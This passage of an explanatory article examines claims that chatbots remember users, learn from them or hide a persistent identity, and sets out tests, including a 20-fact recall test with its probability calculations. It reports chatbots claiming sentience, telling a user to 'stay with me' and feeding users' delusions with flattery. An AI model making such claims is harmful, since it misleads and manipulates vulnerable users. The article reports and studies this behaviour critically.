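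*Me, Myself, and π* (2026) is more favourable, concluding that frontier models have some access to their own tendencies that an outsider lacks. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, calls the results mixed. This question has limited bearing on claims about memory, because even a model that could inspect its present state perfectly would need a record of its earlier state to detect that it had changed.

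### People who believed a chatbot had woken up

Some users conclude from a chatbot's statements that it has a lasting self. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) studied 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who reported, or whose families reported, psychological harm from chatbot use. A language model labelled the messages, and on a sample its labels matched the majority of human annotators 77.9% of the time. By its count, chatbots claimed or implied sentience in 21.2% of their messages, and did so in every log but one.

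Several users feared that a company would erase "their" chatbot, and they devised rituals and coded messages to carry it from one session to the next. One asked for a text that would preserve the chatbot's personality, received a description beginning "She is mythic, poetic, sensuous, holy, and untamed", and pasted it into many conversations. The chatbot claimed that the text had caused "emergent behavior". The user had in effect built a memory store by hand, and the personality returned because its description was in the context window.

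The percentages don't apply to ordinary users, because many of these 19 people came from a support group and Moore and colleagues excluded logs without signs of delusion. Conversations tended to continue for over 50% longer after a chatbot claimed to be sentient, but this correlation doesn't establish whether the claims kept people talking or whether absorbed users prompted more of the claims.

Lopez (2025), in *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, looked through hundreds or possibly thousands of Reddit accounts. According to CivAI's *Parasitic AI*, a shorter version of the survey, people were posting on behalf of AIs that claimed to be sentient and wrote about recursion and "The Spiral". *Persona Parasitology* describes how these personas spread between users and between models through "seeds", pieces of text that people copy. If a persona appears in another company's model after someone pastes in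 its seed, it can't depend on anything the first model stored.

*So You Think You’ve Awoken ChatGPT*, a blog post, explains how a persona can also arise without copied text. Training teaches a model to infer what kind of text it is continuing and to give replies people like. Leading questions about consciousness suggest that the user wants to talk to a newly awakened AI, so the model plays that part. One user, who had a psychotic episode after such conversations, later recognised that they had asked leading questions and got leading answers. The post adds that chatbots often name themselves "Nova", so a chatbot that gives this name twice may be repeating a common choice.

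A commenter from AE Studio, a company that studies whether these systems have experiences, objected that nobody knows the answer. The commenter cited unpublished results in which models were more likely to claim experiences when researchers suppressed internal features related to deception. The post's author replied that models might be conscious, but if so, they are probably just as conscious when helping with geometry homework. Someone can therefore reject the claim that their conversations woke the chatbot up without deciding whether it is conscious.

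Developers can change how often models make these claims. OpenAI and Anthropic have added restrictions in response to mental health concerns. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) reports that GPT-4o claimed consciousness and told a user to "stay with me", whereas GPT-5 avoided such claims and tried to calm the user. Moore and colleagues still found flattery and delusional content in GPT-5 conversations. A user who doesn't know that the model has changed could think that a single being has changed its attitude.

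### Four claims and how to check them

The controls below help distinguish recall through a memory feature from a guess, the use of text already in the conversation, and a change to the model.

| Claim | Other explanations | Control |
|---|---|---|
| "It recalled me." | A saved memory or a search of old chats; text earlier in the same chat; a good guess | Ask about random facts in new sessions, with memory on and with it off. |
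| "It learned from my correction." | The correction is still in the context; the harness saved a note; the model often gets such cases right anyway | Try new cases in a new session with memory off, and in an account that never received the correction. |
| "It keeps a hidden identity." | A persona in saved memories or custom instructions; pasted text; leading questions; a common choice of name | Ask neutral questions from a new account, then paste the persona's text into that account. |
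| "It got smarter this week." | A new model version; a changed system prompt or tool; more notes about the user; easier questions | Give the same fixed questions to the old account and a new one, before and after the week. |

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) shows how much a model can adapt to feedback without any lasting change. Models were offered nine programming jobs in a row, gaining $1 for each success and losing $1 for each failure. They could decline a job, and had a 50% chance of being able to do each one. Earlier jobs and their outcomes stayed in the context. By the fifth job, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half of the jobs it was offered, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed. A new session without the transcript would start with the old overconfidence, even though Claude might have seemed to learn its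 limits in the first session.

To test a claim that a chatbot has a hidden identity, the user can also ask it to choose a secret without writing it down. *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the example of picking a number between one and ten. A person can remember the number the next day, but if a chatbot only replies "I've chosen", the transcript doesn't contain the number, so a later session can't retrieve it from there. If the later session answers "seven", the user should also use several new accounts to ask the chatbot to pick a number, because seven may be the number the model picks most often.

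Testing the last claim in the table requires using the same questions and marking rules each week, and a marker who doesn't know which week each answer came from. If a new account improves as much as the old one, the user's conversations probably didn't cause the improvement. If only the old account improves, switching off its memory can show whether saved notes are responsible. Developers can also send the questions through an API, where Jarin and colleagues found no long-term memory feature, and choose a fixed model version if the company offers one.

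### Planting 20 facts

A user can test recall by writing 20 questions with ten possible answers each, such as which of ten towns an invented cousin lives in. Software picks one answer to each question at random, and the user mentions the chosen answers in ordinary chats. A few days later, the user opens a new session and asks the questions, listing the ten options in random order and insisting that the chatbot choose one.

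Making a chatbot choose from a set of answers lets testers know how often it would be right by guessing, and may reveal facts that an open question would miss. With all memory on, Replika never gave a user's legal name when Jarin and colleagues asked for it directly, but gave it in 75% of responses when they asked it to complete a sentence. Copilot revealed a user's age only when a task required it.

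If the chatbot has no access to the facts, it has a 1/10 chance of getting each one right. The probability of exactly k correct answers is:

P(k) = C(20, k) × 0.1ᵏ × 0.9²⁰⁻ᵏ

C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the 20 answers are correct. The probabilities for zero to four correct answers are 12.2%, 27.0%, 28.5%, 19.0% and 9.0%, which add up to 95.7%. Five or more correct answers therefore happen by chance about 4% of the time.

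The user should then ask the same questions with memory off. A language model gives some answers more often than others, but this doesn't affect the 4% figure if the facts are drawn truly at random, because each answer still has a 1/10 chance of being right. The figure no longer holds if the user picks the facts, because people also tend to choose common names, colours and numbers. If the model's most frequent answers match the user's choices 30% of the time, it will get five or more right in 76% of tests without remembering anything. It would do about as well with memory off, which would reveal the problem.

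Even a fair draw will include five or more of the answers the model guesses most often about once in 23 tests. The chatbot may then give the same correct guesses every time the user repeats the questions, which will look like confirmation. A score of six with memory on and six with it off suggests guessing, whereas 14 with memory on and two with it off is strong evidence that the memory feature supplied the facts. A borderline result calls for a new set of random facts.

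Switching memory off may not remove everything, just as deleting it did not always do so in the audit by Jarin and colleagues. The user should therefore also ask the same questions from a new account that has never received the facts. If the original account with memory off still does much better than the new one, the facts are probably reaching the model through some other store or setting.

### Small effects and later training

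A low score can't rule out a weak memory. If the chatbot retrieves 10% of the facts and guesses the rest, it has a 19% chance of getting each question right and will reach five correct answers in only about a third of tests. If it retrieves 30%, it will reach five in 91% of tests. With 200 facts, guessing alone would produce 28 or more correct answers about 4% of the time, while a chatbot that retrieves 10% would do so about 97% of the time.

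The test also can't detect later changes that occur if the company trains its next model on the user's chats. The user could repeat the questions after each release, in an account that has never received the facts. But a score at chance level wouldn't show that the company had left the chats out of training, because a model can be trained on a sentence and still be unable to reproduce the fact in it.
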